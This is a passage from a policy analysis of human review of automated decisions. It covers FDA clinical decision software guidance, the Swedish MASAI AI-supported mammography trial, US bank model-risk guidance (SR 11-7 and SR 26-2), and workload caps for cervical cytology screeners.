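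The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, also kept time-critical software under regulation, but under the third criterion. Critics objected that the statute's wording on recommendations has nothing to do with urgency. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA has moved the limit to the fourth criterion without changing its overall approach. Placing it there makes more sense, since lack of time affects whether someone can review advice independently.

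Neither version of the guidance defines "time-critical", as Covington points out. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), by lawyers at Polsinelli, warns that the term could cover many areas of health care. Some of the FDA's own examples are far from emergencies, such as software that uses daily heart rate and oxygen readings to predict whether someone with heart failure will need to go into hospital.

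*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by the law firm Cooley, objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single article from 2004. Better evidence now exists, including the countdown experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, but it is mixed. The FDA therefore has a reason to update its sources, but people still can't review evidence they have no time to open.

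These law firms advise companies that would like less regulation, and they complain that the time limit covers too much software. It may also cover too little, because a doctor can be short of time even when the decision isn't urgent. In several examples of exempt software, the FDA writes that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the guidelines or studies behind the advice, but the guidance doesn't require anyone to check that they do.

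Suppose a clinic doctor sees 20 patients a day for 15 minutes each, and the software makes one recommendation per patient. If reviewing the basis for each recommendation takes six minutes, the reviews take two of the doctor's five hours with patients. A doctor who can't spare those two hours may spend less time reviewing a ten-year risk score than a hospital colleague spends on a 24-hour one. The FDA considers how soon a decision is due, but not how many decisions the doctor has to make that day, which V × L ≤ C would account for.

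The FDA could recommend that developers measure how long an ordinary user needs to review the advice and state the result on the label. Hospitals could then tell whether they had enough staff to use the software as intended. The agency probably couldn't go much further under the current statute, because the exemption depends on what the software is intended to do, not on how a clinic schedules its work.

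### One radiologist or two

Software that reads mammograms doesn't qualify for the exemption, because it analyses images. The largest trial of risk-tiered review, Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested this kind of software. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. MASAI used an AI system to decide which mammograms needed the second radiologist.

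Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9. Two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2 per cent of the total.

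The radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could also display the AI's marks on suspicious areas. Their instructions were to read the image without the marks first. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so they knew when they had AI support.

| | AI-supported group | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
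| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that the AI-supported group needed 44.2 per cent fewer readings, that radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers, and that false alarms hardly changed.

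The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years. Some have grown since the screening, and a radiologist could have found others at the time. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives final results of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it.

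The press release *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) presented this as a 12 per cent reduction. But the difference could easily be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, which they narrowly did. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but doesn't establish that it is better.

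Similar caution applies to the extra cancers found at screening. Radiologists found 76 more in the AI-supported group, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have appeared within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have harmed the patient. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive cancers most likely to be harmless, which is reassuring.

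### How well the score sorted the mammograms

An earlier safety analysis of the first 80,000 or so women gives the results for each tier. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported these figures for the AI-supported group:

| AI risk score | Mammograms | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found |
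|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,080 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The top tier contained 85 per cent of the cancers that radiologists found. This flag was far better than the one in the benefits office example, where a fifth of the drafts held 60 per cent of the errors. The comparison makes the AI look slightly better than it is, because two radiologists read the scans in the top tier and only one read those in the other tiers.

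Sorting mammograms this way may also counter the low-prevalence effect. Cancer appears in about one in 200 screening mammograms, but it appeared in one in 14 of those in the top tier. The researchers showed radiologists the scores partly to help them miss fewer cancers in high-risk mammograms and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones. But a radiologist who knows a mammogram has scored 2 has little reason to expect a cancer, and may overlook one that the AI has also missed.

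The AI labelled 1.2 per cent of mammograms as extra high risk. The radiologists had instructions to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9 per cent of them. Hernström and colleagues credit the radiologists' willingness to dismiss the AI's flags with keeping false alarms low.

### How much human review the trial removed

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every mammogram, but a second radiologist read only the higher-risk ones, which were fewer than one in ten. The trial is therefore good evidence against requiring two readers for every mammogram, but it did not test whether hospitals could leave some unread.

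If radiologists had stopped reading mammograms that scored 1 to 7, they would have avoided about two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers found in the safety analysis. But a radiologist may know something that the image doesn't show. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, a quarter of those called back had reported a symptom, such as a lump. A hospital that skipped these readings would need another way to act on the symptoms patients report.

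Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, examined AI as the only first reader. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, AI alone found about 2 per cent fewer cancers than two radiologists, a difference within the study's accepted margin. Two radiologists still discussed the suspicious cases before deciding whether to call a woman back, but they would not have seen the mammograms that the AI classified as clear.

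MASAI also removed most second readings and gave the remaining readers AI support at the same time, so its results can't show how much each change contributed. The support probably produced much of the benefit, since AI support raised cancer detection by 13.8 per cent in a Korean study, described in the same review, where one radiologist read each mammogram. A hospital that used the score to cut second readings but didn't show radiologists the AI's marks could not assume it would get MASAI's results.

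The 44 per cent reduction is in the number of readings. Lång and colleagues estimated the time saved, rather than measuring it, by assuming that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, or one every 72 seconds. Looking at the AI's marks could make each reading longer. At that starting speed, the saving would disappear if AI-supported readings took about 129 seconds on average, but it seems unlikely that they slowed down that much.

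The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were mostly very experienced. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on AI if studies show it to be safe. Radiologists in the trial seem to have worked better with the system over time, which Hernström and colleagues suggest could partly reflect growing trust. That trust could do harm if a software update made the system worse and nobody noticed.

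Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. National cancer records can reveal a cancer the screening missed, even if the AI gave the mammogram a low score. The benefits office has no such records and would have to rely on checking random samples of its low-risk drafts.

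## Model-risk guidance for banks

Like breast-screening programmes, banks eventually learn about many of their models' mistakes, because some borrowers rated as safe stop paying. American regulators' guidance on model risk relies heavily on such results. Banks that follow it check whether a model works and keep checking while they use it, but they don't have to approve each output.

The Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 21-page document with a 12-page one, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model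 Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

### Testing the model instead of the forecast

Suppose a model gives a borrower a 2 per cent chance of defaulting within a year, and the borrower defaults. The forecast could still be right, since two in every hundred such borrowers should default. A reviewer could check the income figure the model used, but couldn't prove from this one borrower that the right answer was 2 per cent and not 4. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore wrote that the purpose of comparing forecasts with results is "to test the model, not individual forecast values".

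Validation has three parts in both versions. Specialists evaluate conceptual soundness by examining whether the model's design, data and assumptions make sense for its purpose. They might find, for example, that the developers used data only from years in which house prices rose. Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what later happened. One form, back-testing, uses results from a period that the developers didn't use to build the model. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still suits the bank's products, customers and market.

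Suppose a bank has 50,000 mortgages and its model gives each a 2 per cent chance of default. The model predicts 1,000 defaults in a year. If borrowers default independently, chance alone would keep the total between about 940 and 1,060 in 95 years out of 100, so an actual total of 1,040 looks fine. But among the bank's 2,000 self-employed borrowers, 80 defaulted when the model predicted 40, and chance would rarely produce more than 52. The model is badly wrong about self-employed people, which the bank would not notice if it tested only the total. (Real defaults aren't independent, because a recession causes many at once, so banks need wider ranges than these.)

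Checking 50,000 mortgage forecasts at six minutes each would take 5,000 hours, but a back-test takes roughly the same effort for 500,000 mortgages as for 50,000. The work of validation depends mainly on how many models a bank has and how often they change, so validation suits high volumes, where checking every output is hard.

However, outcomes analysis works only if the organisation finds out what happened. A bank learns of defaults in the normal course of business, though it has to wait five years to test a five-year forecast fully. The 2011 guidance recommends early-warning measures in the meantime, and missed payments in a loan's first months would be an obvious one. The benefits office may never hear of many of its mistakes, so it would need to check its random sample of drafts before it could analyse outcomes.

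### Expertise, independence and standing

Both versions rely on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. Under SR 26-2, they need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. The Polish employment advisers whose managers forbade overrides lacked that standing. Cigna's medical directors, whose employer reportedly scored them on how quickly they cleared cases, arguably lacked independence.

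In 2011 the agencies listed incentives, competence and influence instead. The two lists largely overlap, but incentives cover more than independence. The 2011 guidance recommends linking validators' pay and performance reviews to the quality of their work, while SR 26-2 doesn't mention pay. The 2011 guidance also suggests judging validators' influence by whether the bank has changed models because of their findings. Such changes are better evidence of influence than an organisation chart, but, as with override rates, a validator may have prompted few changes because the models were good.

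Neither version makes time a condition of effective challenge. The 2011 guidance calls for "appropriate resources" for validation, and SR 26-2 mentions procedures for allocating resources. But a validator with independence, expertise and standing would meet all three conditions on paper, even with 50 models to validate by the end of the month.

### A mortgage model and a marketing model

SR 26-2 lets a bank vary its checks according to each model's materiality, which depends on the model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and the bank can measure it by, for instance, the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that help it meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may only need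 to identify the model, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material.

Suppose the bank's 50,000 mortgages are worth $10 billion, and it uses the default model to approve loans and set money aside for losses. It also has a small model that picks 5,000 customers to receive a letter about a savings account, and each letter costs $1. The table shows checks that would fit the guidance. The intervals are illustrative, since SR 26-2 doesn't set any.

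| | Mortgage-default model | Marketing model |
|---|---|---|
| What depends on it | $10 billion in loans | $5,000 per mailing |
| Before first use | Independent experts test its design, data and assumptions | Staff list it in the bank's inventory of models, with its purpose and owner |
| Results | Every quarter, compare predicted and actual defaults, in total and by type of borrower | Once a year, compare the response rate with that of randomly chosen customers |
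| Full validation | Every year, and after any major change | Only if the model becomes material |

The marketing model could become material without any change to its code if the bank started using it to choose who receives loan offers, because its purpose and exposure would both change. To catch such changes, the inventory should record what the bank uses each model for as well as how it works.

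Tiering saves a lot of work. Suppose a bank has 400 models and a full validation takes 100 hours. Validating every model each year would take 40,000 hours, the work of about 27 people at 1,500 hours each. If the bank rates 300 models as immaterial, spends five hours a year monitoring each of them, and fully validates the other 100, the total falls to 11,500 hours, which eight people can manage.

### What changed in 2026

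| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies theories, techniques and assumptions to data to produce estimates | Only complex methods, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, which may include damage to the bank's reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
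| Periodic review | Every model, at least once a year | No set interval |
| Full validation | Generally good practice at "some fixed interval" | Timing varies with the model and practical constraints |
| Overrides | Banks should document and analyse them | Not mentioned |

The annual review in the 2011 guidance could simply confirm that earlier validation work was still sound, and the agencies never specified the "fixed interval" at which a bank should repeat full validation. But some banks took it to mean a year, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), and even small banks with simple models carried out full validations annually. The OCC therefore stated in October 2025 that community banks, those with up to $30 billion in assets, need not validate their models every year. It also promised not to criticise a community bank solely for how often or how extensively it validates,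 if the bank's choice was reasonable.

Under SR 26-2, the timing of validation depends on factors such as the model's purpose, how often it changes and the limits of the data. This is sensible, since a model that changes every month needs attention more often than one that has been stable for years. But the list also includes "other practical constraints", which could easily cover a shortage of validators. A bank with an urgent business need may also use a model before validating it, and the agencies then recommend precautions such as limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

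SR 26-2's narrower definition of a model leaves out some systems that can do harm. It probably wouldn't cover software that refused bank customers' requests by only matching codes against a list, as Cigna's PxDx did, however many people the software affected.

The new guidance, SR 26-2, is also weaker because it omits the earlier passage on overrides. In 2011 the agencies recommended that banks find out why staff had overruled a model and whether the resulting decisions were better. If staff overruled a model often, or consistently improved on it, the model probably needed work, so corrections to individual outputs served as evidence about the whole system. Banks can still collect this evidence, but the agencies no longer recommend it.

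### Guidance without penalties

Banks don't have to follow SR 26-2. The FDIC's *Agencies Issue Revised Model Risk Guidance* (2026) confirms that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or amounts to an "unsafe or unsound" practice. In August the OCC (2026) announced a joint final rule with the FDIC on such practices, saying it wanted supervisors to focus on the most significant risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because they could obstruct oversight of risks that AI increases.

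OCC guidance probably won't set a minimum number of hours per validation. The OCC's rule on supervisory guidance, which CustomsMobile reproduces, commits the agency to limiting numerical thresholds and treating any it does use as examples.

SR 26-2 is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may be relevant to smaller ones that rely heavily on complex models. State regulators supervise about 79 per cent of American banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the regulators' umbrella group has published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

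The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out many of the concerns about AI agents on their own. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which accompanied SR 26-2 in April, said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI. As of early December, they do not appear to have issued one.

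On 4 November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of generative and agentic AI, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). (Following a presidential order, the agency now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence".) The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

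A bank can have someone approve each output before using it, or have someone monitor the system who can intervene. Under the OCC's framework, the choice may depend on the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, whether its actions are reversible and how many it performs, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Volume is a useful addition, because Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention it. But a bank whose system makes a million decisions a day could conclude either that there are too many for people to approve or that the system is too dangerous to run without approval.

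The OCC also lets a bank consider human oversight when it rates a system's risk. That is reasonable if the oversight works, but otherwise the bank could give the system a lower rating because an employee signs its outputs, then use that rating to justify weaker controls elsewhere. The European Commission's draft guidelines avoid this problem because human review doesn't affect how a system is classified under them. The OCC's framework, like SR 26-2, creates no binding requirements.

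### When small models fail together

A bank that rates its models one by one can miss a risk they share. Suppose it treats a model as immaterial if its failures could cost less than $5 million a year. It has 60 such models, each with a 2 per cent chance of failing in any year, and each failure costs $2 million. If the models fail independently, the bank loses an average of $2.4 million a year, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million.

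Now suppose all 60 models use the same house-price index and fail only when the index is wrong, which has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year. The average annual loss is still $2.4 million, but the bank now has a one-in-fifty chance each year of losing $120 million. The ratings of the individual models would not show this risk.

Both versions of the guidance recommend assessing model risk in aggregate as well as individually, including the risk from shared data, assumptions and methods. But they don't explain how to combine the ratings, and a bank that only monitors its immaterial models separately could satisfy most of SR 26-2 without noticing the shared index. Comparing two of the models wouldn't help either, because both would make the same mistake. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that close agreement with a benchmark can give a false sense of comfort.

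A practical solution is to rate the index as if it were a model, using the combined exposure of everything that depends on it. The bank could then test the index once instead of fully validating 60 models. It would need to know which models use the index. The 2011 guidance describes a list of each model's inputs and their sources as a useful part of the inventory, while SR 26-2 calls more generally for enough information to understand individual and aggregate risk.

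Banks may also depend on the same supplier. If ten banks each buy a small fraud-detection model from one company, each could reasonably rate it as immaterial, but a faulty update could reach all ten on the same day. A bank can't tell from its own inventory which other banks use the same supplier, so supervisors would have to compare inventories.

### The bank rates its own models

Under SR 26-2, the bank decides which of its models are material. In the earlier example, each model it rates as immaterial saves 95 hours of work a year, so managers who are short of validators have a strong incentive to give models that rating. The Federal Reserve and OCC also noted in 2011 that staff are less likely to question a model whose results benefit them, and may assume it is safe because its results look good for the bank.

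No published study appears to show how often banks underrate their models' risk. The OCC's 2025 statement describes small banks doing more validation than they needed to, but those banks understood the guidance as a set of requirements. Now that the agencies have promised not to criticise departures from it, banks are under less pressure to validate too much and could more easily validate too little.

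A bank loses its own money if a default model is too optimistic, so it has good reason to validate a large mortgage model properly even when no regulator is watching. Cigna may have lacked that incentive, and it is much weaker for a bank when mistakes mainly hurt customers. A model that wrongly refuses a few hundred applicants costs the bank only the profit on those loans, and the bank may never discover the mistake.

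The bank could test the ratings by fully validating a few randomly chosen models rated immaterial each year, much as the benefits office would check a random sample of unflagged drafts. Validating six of the 300 each year would add less than 600 hours of work. Managers would also know that any model they underrated might be chosen.

Britain's rules are more explicit about checking the ratings. The Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, covers banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The regulator expects them to rate their models by materiality and complexity, and to have an informed party review the ratings periodically. In the United States, a bank's internal auditors might do this as part of their general assessment of model risk management, but SR 26-2 doesn't specifically recommend it.

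Canada's Guideline E-23, due to take effect in May 2027, has a wider scope than the American or British rules. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and expressly covers AI and machine learning. Like the other two, it scales the work to each model's risk and doesn't require a person to verify every output.

### One refused applicant

A bank may refuse a mortgage because its software recorded the applicant's annual income as $6,000 instead of $60,000. The bank's model may have passed every back-test, and its estimate may be right for someone who earns $6,000. But the applicant still has a claim to individual consideration and needs somebody to check the payslips.

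Outcomes analysis also misses mistaken refusals, because a bank learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the applicants it turned away would have. A model that is far too harsh on some group can therefore do well in back-tests.

Overrides are one of the few sources of evidence about applicants the model refuses. Suppose loan officers approve 100 of these applicants, each with a predicted 20 per cent chance of default. If only five default instead of the expected 20, either the model overestimates risk in general or the officers are good at spotting reliable borrowers whose risk it overestimates. Either would be useful for the bank to know. But officers choose which refusals to overrule, so these borrowers aren't a random sample of refused applicants. A bank could get better evidence by lending to some refused applicants at random, but it would probably lose money on many of those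 loans.

A public office would need to change the definition of materiality before using this approach. SR 26-2 measures exposure by the model's importance to the bank and defines model risk by its financial consequences. A model that handles 300 requests a year from borrowers in financial difficulty could be immaterial to a bank with billions in assets, yet its mistakes might cause families to lose their homes. The factors that Morrison Foerster lists from the OCC's November framework are better suited to decisions about people because they include the impact on customers and whether a decision is reversible.

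With that change, the benefits office could use much of the banks' method. It could list every system that affects a claim, test the drafts separately for seasonal workers and other groups, and give independent experts the power to suspend the software. It would still need officials to examine individual complaints, and they should share their findings with the validators. When a claimant shows that the system misread a payslip, the office owes that person a corrected payment and has good reason to test how the system reads other claimants' payslips.

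## Workload caps, staffing duties and limits on intake

Banks save reviewers' time by testing their models instead of approving every estimate. If the law still requires a person to examine every item, regulators can make time for it by limiting how many items one person examines in a day, requiring organisations to employ enough reviewers, or limiting how many items come in. Software can also take over part of the check.

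The United States has for decades capped the workload of reviewers who screen for cervical cancer. In a Pap test, a clinician collects cells from the cervix and a laboratory spreads them on a glass slide. A specialist called a cytotechnologist, or screener, searches the slide under a microscope for abnormal cells. A supervisor must confirm every abnormal result, but most negative results depend on the screener alone.

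### From "Pap mills" to 100 slides a day

Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, recounts a November 1987 Wall Street Journal report that cut-rate "Pap mills" gave screeners an incentive to rush. Some laboratories paid by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

California already had a limit of 75 slides a day, but it was easy to evade. The Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears* reports that the law barred laboratories from asking screeners for more than 75 but let screeners volunteer for more, and that many laboratories paid by the slide. The head of the state's cytotechnologists' association estimated that about 150 screeners around Los Angeles had two jobs and averaged 150 to 250 slides a day. State officials later shut the country's largest Pap smear laboratory, in Tarzana, after a survey team reported a 21 per cent error rate, according to the Los Angeles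 Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*.

Press coverage contributed to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, known as CLIA, according to the CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*. (The CDC is the federal public health agency.) The workload limits under CLIA are meant to prevent mistakes caused by fatigue or haste. The current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations, work like this:

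- Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting every laboratory where they work.
- They must spread 100 slides over at least an eight-hour workday. For anyone who examines slides for less time, the limit is hours × 100 / 8.
- A supervisor sets a personal limit for each screener, based on accuracy, and reassesses it at least every six months.
- Before reporting results, the laboratory re-examines at least 10 per cent of the cases that screeners called negative. It selects them at random and includes some patients at higher risk.

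These rules close the Californian loopholes because the cap applies to a person's total across all jobs and covers volunteers too. Prorating the cap also limits how fast a person may screen. A full day at the cap allows 4.8 minutes per slide, and someone who screens for four hours may examine only 50 slides. Paxton quotes Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector, who points out that a laboratory with one slide a year could theoretically break the limit by examining it in four minutes.

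Personal limits are sensible because some people need more time than others, but Bredt estimated in 2010 that laboratories had set 95 to 99 per cent of screeners at the maximum. The 10 per cent re-examination may give supervisors too little evidence to set lower limits. In an illustration by the CDC, a laboratory finds 20 abnormal slides in 1,000 and misses five. At that rate, a screener who examines 9,600 slides in six months misses 48, and a 10 per cent sample contains about five of them. *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) cites an estimate that second looks find only about 30 per cent of missed cases. The supervisor would therefore see one or two of the screener's mistakes, compared with about three for a colleague who misses twice as many, and chance could easily hide that difference.

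Planting known errors in the work would be more informative. CAP Today's *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy* describes a proposal to mix slides with known abnormalities into routine work and measure how many each screener finds.

If a screener exceeds the cap, the laboratory must rescreen every slide from that day, but Bredt said he had never seen a laboratory catch a breach itself. Staff checked that nobody had passed 100 slides but forgot to adjust that limit for hours worked. Software can do better, for instance by blocking screeners from signing out more cases once they reach their daily limit, as *Informatics applied to cytology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2008) describes.

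### When a machine chooses where to look

In 2003 the FDA approved the first machine to guide screeners, Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System. It scans each slide and picks 22 fields of view, small areas likely to contain abnormal cells. The screener can report the slide as negative if they find nothing wrong in those fields, but must examine the whole slide if they see anything abnormal. A competing machine, FocalPoint, followed in 2008 and picks ten fields.

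The FDA allowed up to 200 slides a day with the ThinPrep machine and 170 with FocalPoint. The evidence for the 200-slide limit was weak. Elsheikh and colleagues report that the highest average in the ThinPrep trial, 230 slides a day, came from someone who screened for only 4.5 hours a day, and that the researchers scaled the figure up to eight hours. That screener examined about 129 slides a day. Scaling up assumes that people work as fast in the eighth hour as in the first.

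Laboratories and inspectors also disagreed about how to count a slide that needed both a machine-guided review and a full one. The FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* resolved this in July 2010. It counts a full manual review as 1 slide, a machine-guided review as 0.5, and a machine-guided review followed by a full one as 1.5. The day's total must not exceed 100. The table shows one of the FDA's examples.

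| Type of review | Slides | Count for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional Pap smear, manual | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Liquid-based slide, manual | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Machine-guided only | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Machine-guided, then full manual | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Day's total | 115 | | 95 |

The screener has examined 115 slides but used 95 of the day's allowance of 100, so they can do ten more machine-guided reviews if none of those slides needs a full review. If other duties left only seven hours for screening, the limit would be 87.5 and the work already done would exceed it.

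Under this method, a screener can reach 200 slides only if no slide needs a full review. If one in five does, the average slide counts as 0.7 of a slide and the maximum is about 143 slides.

Gutierrez (2016) of the FDA explains in *Cytology Workload Issues* that the weights assume 2.4 minutes for a machine-guided review and 7.2 minutes for one followed by a full review. Renshaw, Underwood and colleagues (2016) timed 11 screeners on 550 slides in *Time consumed by microscopic and nonmicroscopic tasks in image-assisted gynecologic screening* and found averages of 3.0 and 5.6 minutes, respectively. At those speeds, 143 slides would take 8.4 hours without a break if one in five needed a full review. In a second part of the study, screeners took about a minute longer per slide.

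Bredt told Paxton that some in the field considered a weight of 1.5 unfair to screeners who find abnormalities, because they have already learned something about the slide from the machine-guided review. Bredt saw some merit in this argument, but the weight matches the extra work reasonably well. The greater danger is that a manager counts slides without weighting them, because screeners who investigate a doubtful cell then fall behind those who ignore it, who can move on after three minutes.

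### What happened when screeners sped up

Elsheikh and colleagues asked three screeners at an Indianapolis laboratory to work faster in stages. The screeners worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three, and then aimed to go about 15 per cent faster than that for the last two. They examined 9,667 slides with the ThinPrep machine, and their colleagues re-examined every slide.

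| | Usual pace | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full manual review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Missed slides, as a share of abnormal ones | 3.8% | 7.0% |

In interviews afterwards, the screeners said they had ignored subtle signs that would usually have prompted a full review. Two used timers to keep up their pace. They sometimes couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. The screeners set quotas for themselves even though the researchers had told them the targets were not quotas.

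The study is small, and the rise in missed slides, from 11 to 21, could be due to chance. The published counts also don't match the percentages. The individual screeners' results imply that they reported 8.6 per cent of slides as abnormal in the fastest phase, but the combined total implies 9.7 per cent. If the higher figure is right, the fall from 10.4 per cent could also be due to chance. The screeners knew that colleagues would check everything, which may have made them less careful, and no comparison group kept to the slower pace for all eight weeks.

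Even so, the fastest phase would have been within the legal limit. With a fifth of slides needing a full review, 118.5 slides count as about 83 toward the limit. The screeners worked on slides for 6.7 hours a day, for which the prorated limit is almost 84. If accuracy fell as much as the researchers report, a laboratory could comply with the cap while its screeners worked too fast to be accurate.

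Elsheikh (2015) describes a similar study in which three screeners using FocalPoint also found fewer abnormal slides and missed more when they screened over 100 slides a day. A review of studies comparing ThinPrep with manual screening found that the machine helped people detect more serious abnormalities at 60 to 103 slides a day, counting each slide as one, but not at higher workloads. So a tool that improves accuracy at a moderate pace can stop doing so if a laboratory uses it mainly to increase output.

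### Choosing the number

In 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology recommended no more than seven hours of Pap screening a day and a laboratory average of no more than 70 slides per screener, using the FDA's weights. Most major professional societies in the field endorsed the recommendations. The weights make the limit of 70 less strict than it sounds. In Elsheikh's example, a screener who examines 100 slides, 80 by machine-guided review alone and 20 that also need a full review, has a weighted count of 70. The usual pace in the Indianapolis study comes to about 66. According to *Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening* (Roberson, 2012), the cytotechnologists' own society told a federal advisory committee that 100 was too high and 70 might be more appropriate.

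The society also recommended that screeners fully review at least 15 per cent of machine-scanned slides or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal results, whichever is higher. This is useful because skipping full reviews was one of the main ways the Indianapolis screeners saved time. It could still become a formality if screeners met the minimum with easy slides.

The original limit of 100 did not come from experiments. Ann Moriarty, who chaired a professional committee on cytology, told Paxton that the numbers had no scientific backing, and Gutierrez attributes the limit to expert consensus. Moriarty suggested basing the limit on the accuracy that patients need. If screeners find 95 per cent of abnormalities at 40 slides a day and the goal is 95 per cent, the limit should be 40. This approach makes more sense than choosing a round number, but it would require far more screeners.

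Moriarty also warned that a maximum can turn into "something to shoot for". When the first machine came out, managers were rumoured to be telling staff to finish 200 slides before going home. Federal rules forbid laboratories to use the cap as a performance target, but a manager can set a "productivity expectation" just below it. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, thought that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that changing the numbers wouldn't be enough.

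Despite these complaints, Moriarty considered workload limits one of the main reasons screening had improved since 1988. That is plausible given how fast some laboratories worked before. But CLIA also introduced re-examination of negative slides and other controls, so it is hard to say how much the cap contributed.

The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) sets a maximum of 80 gynaecological slides a day, which a laboratory director can raise to 96 for a screener with a good record. An August 2026 proposal would apparently raise the maximum to 100 for everyone and delete the exception. It would also specify that the maximum applies to eight hours spent examining slides, excluding breaks. Someone who examined slides for seven hours could then do 87 instead of 70. The new limit would match the federal maximum, which the professional societies consider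 too high for machine-guided work.

The federal rules may change too. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) and others answered a government request for information on the CLIA rules in September. *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* (Sundling, 2026) reports that a pathologists' society expects a proposal to loosen the rules. It isn't clear whether that would affect the workload limits.

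AI is making reviews much shorter. Hologic's newer system, Genius, selects suspicious cells and, according to FDA documents, shows them in a gallery beside an image of the whole sample. In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, reviews took an average of 70 seconds with Genius and 138 with the older ThinPrep machine, and agreement with the final diagnosis was similar. Du, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists*, report that review time fell from three minutes to 30 seconds when screeners looked only at the 20 most suspicious cells. Experts found no high-grade abnormalities among the 29,625 slides the AI had classified as negative, although 512 had milder ones.

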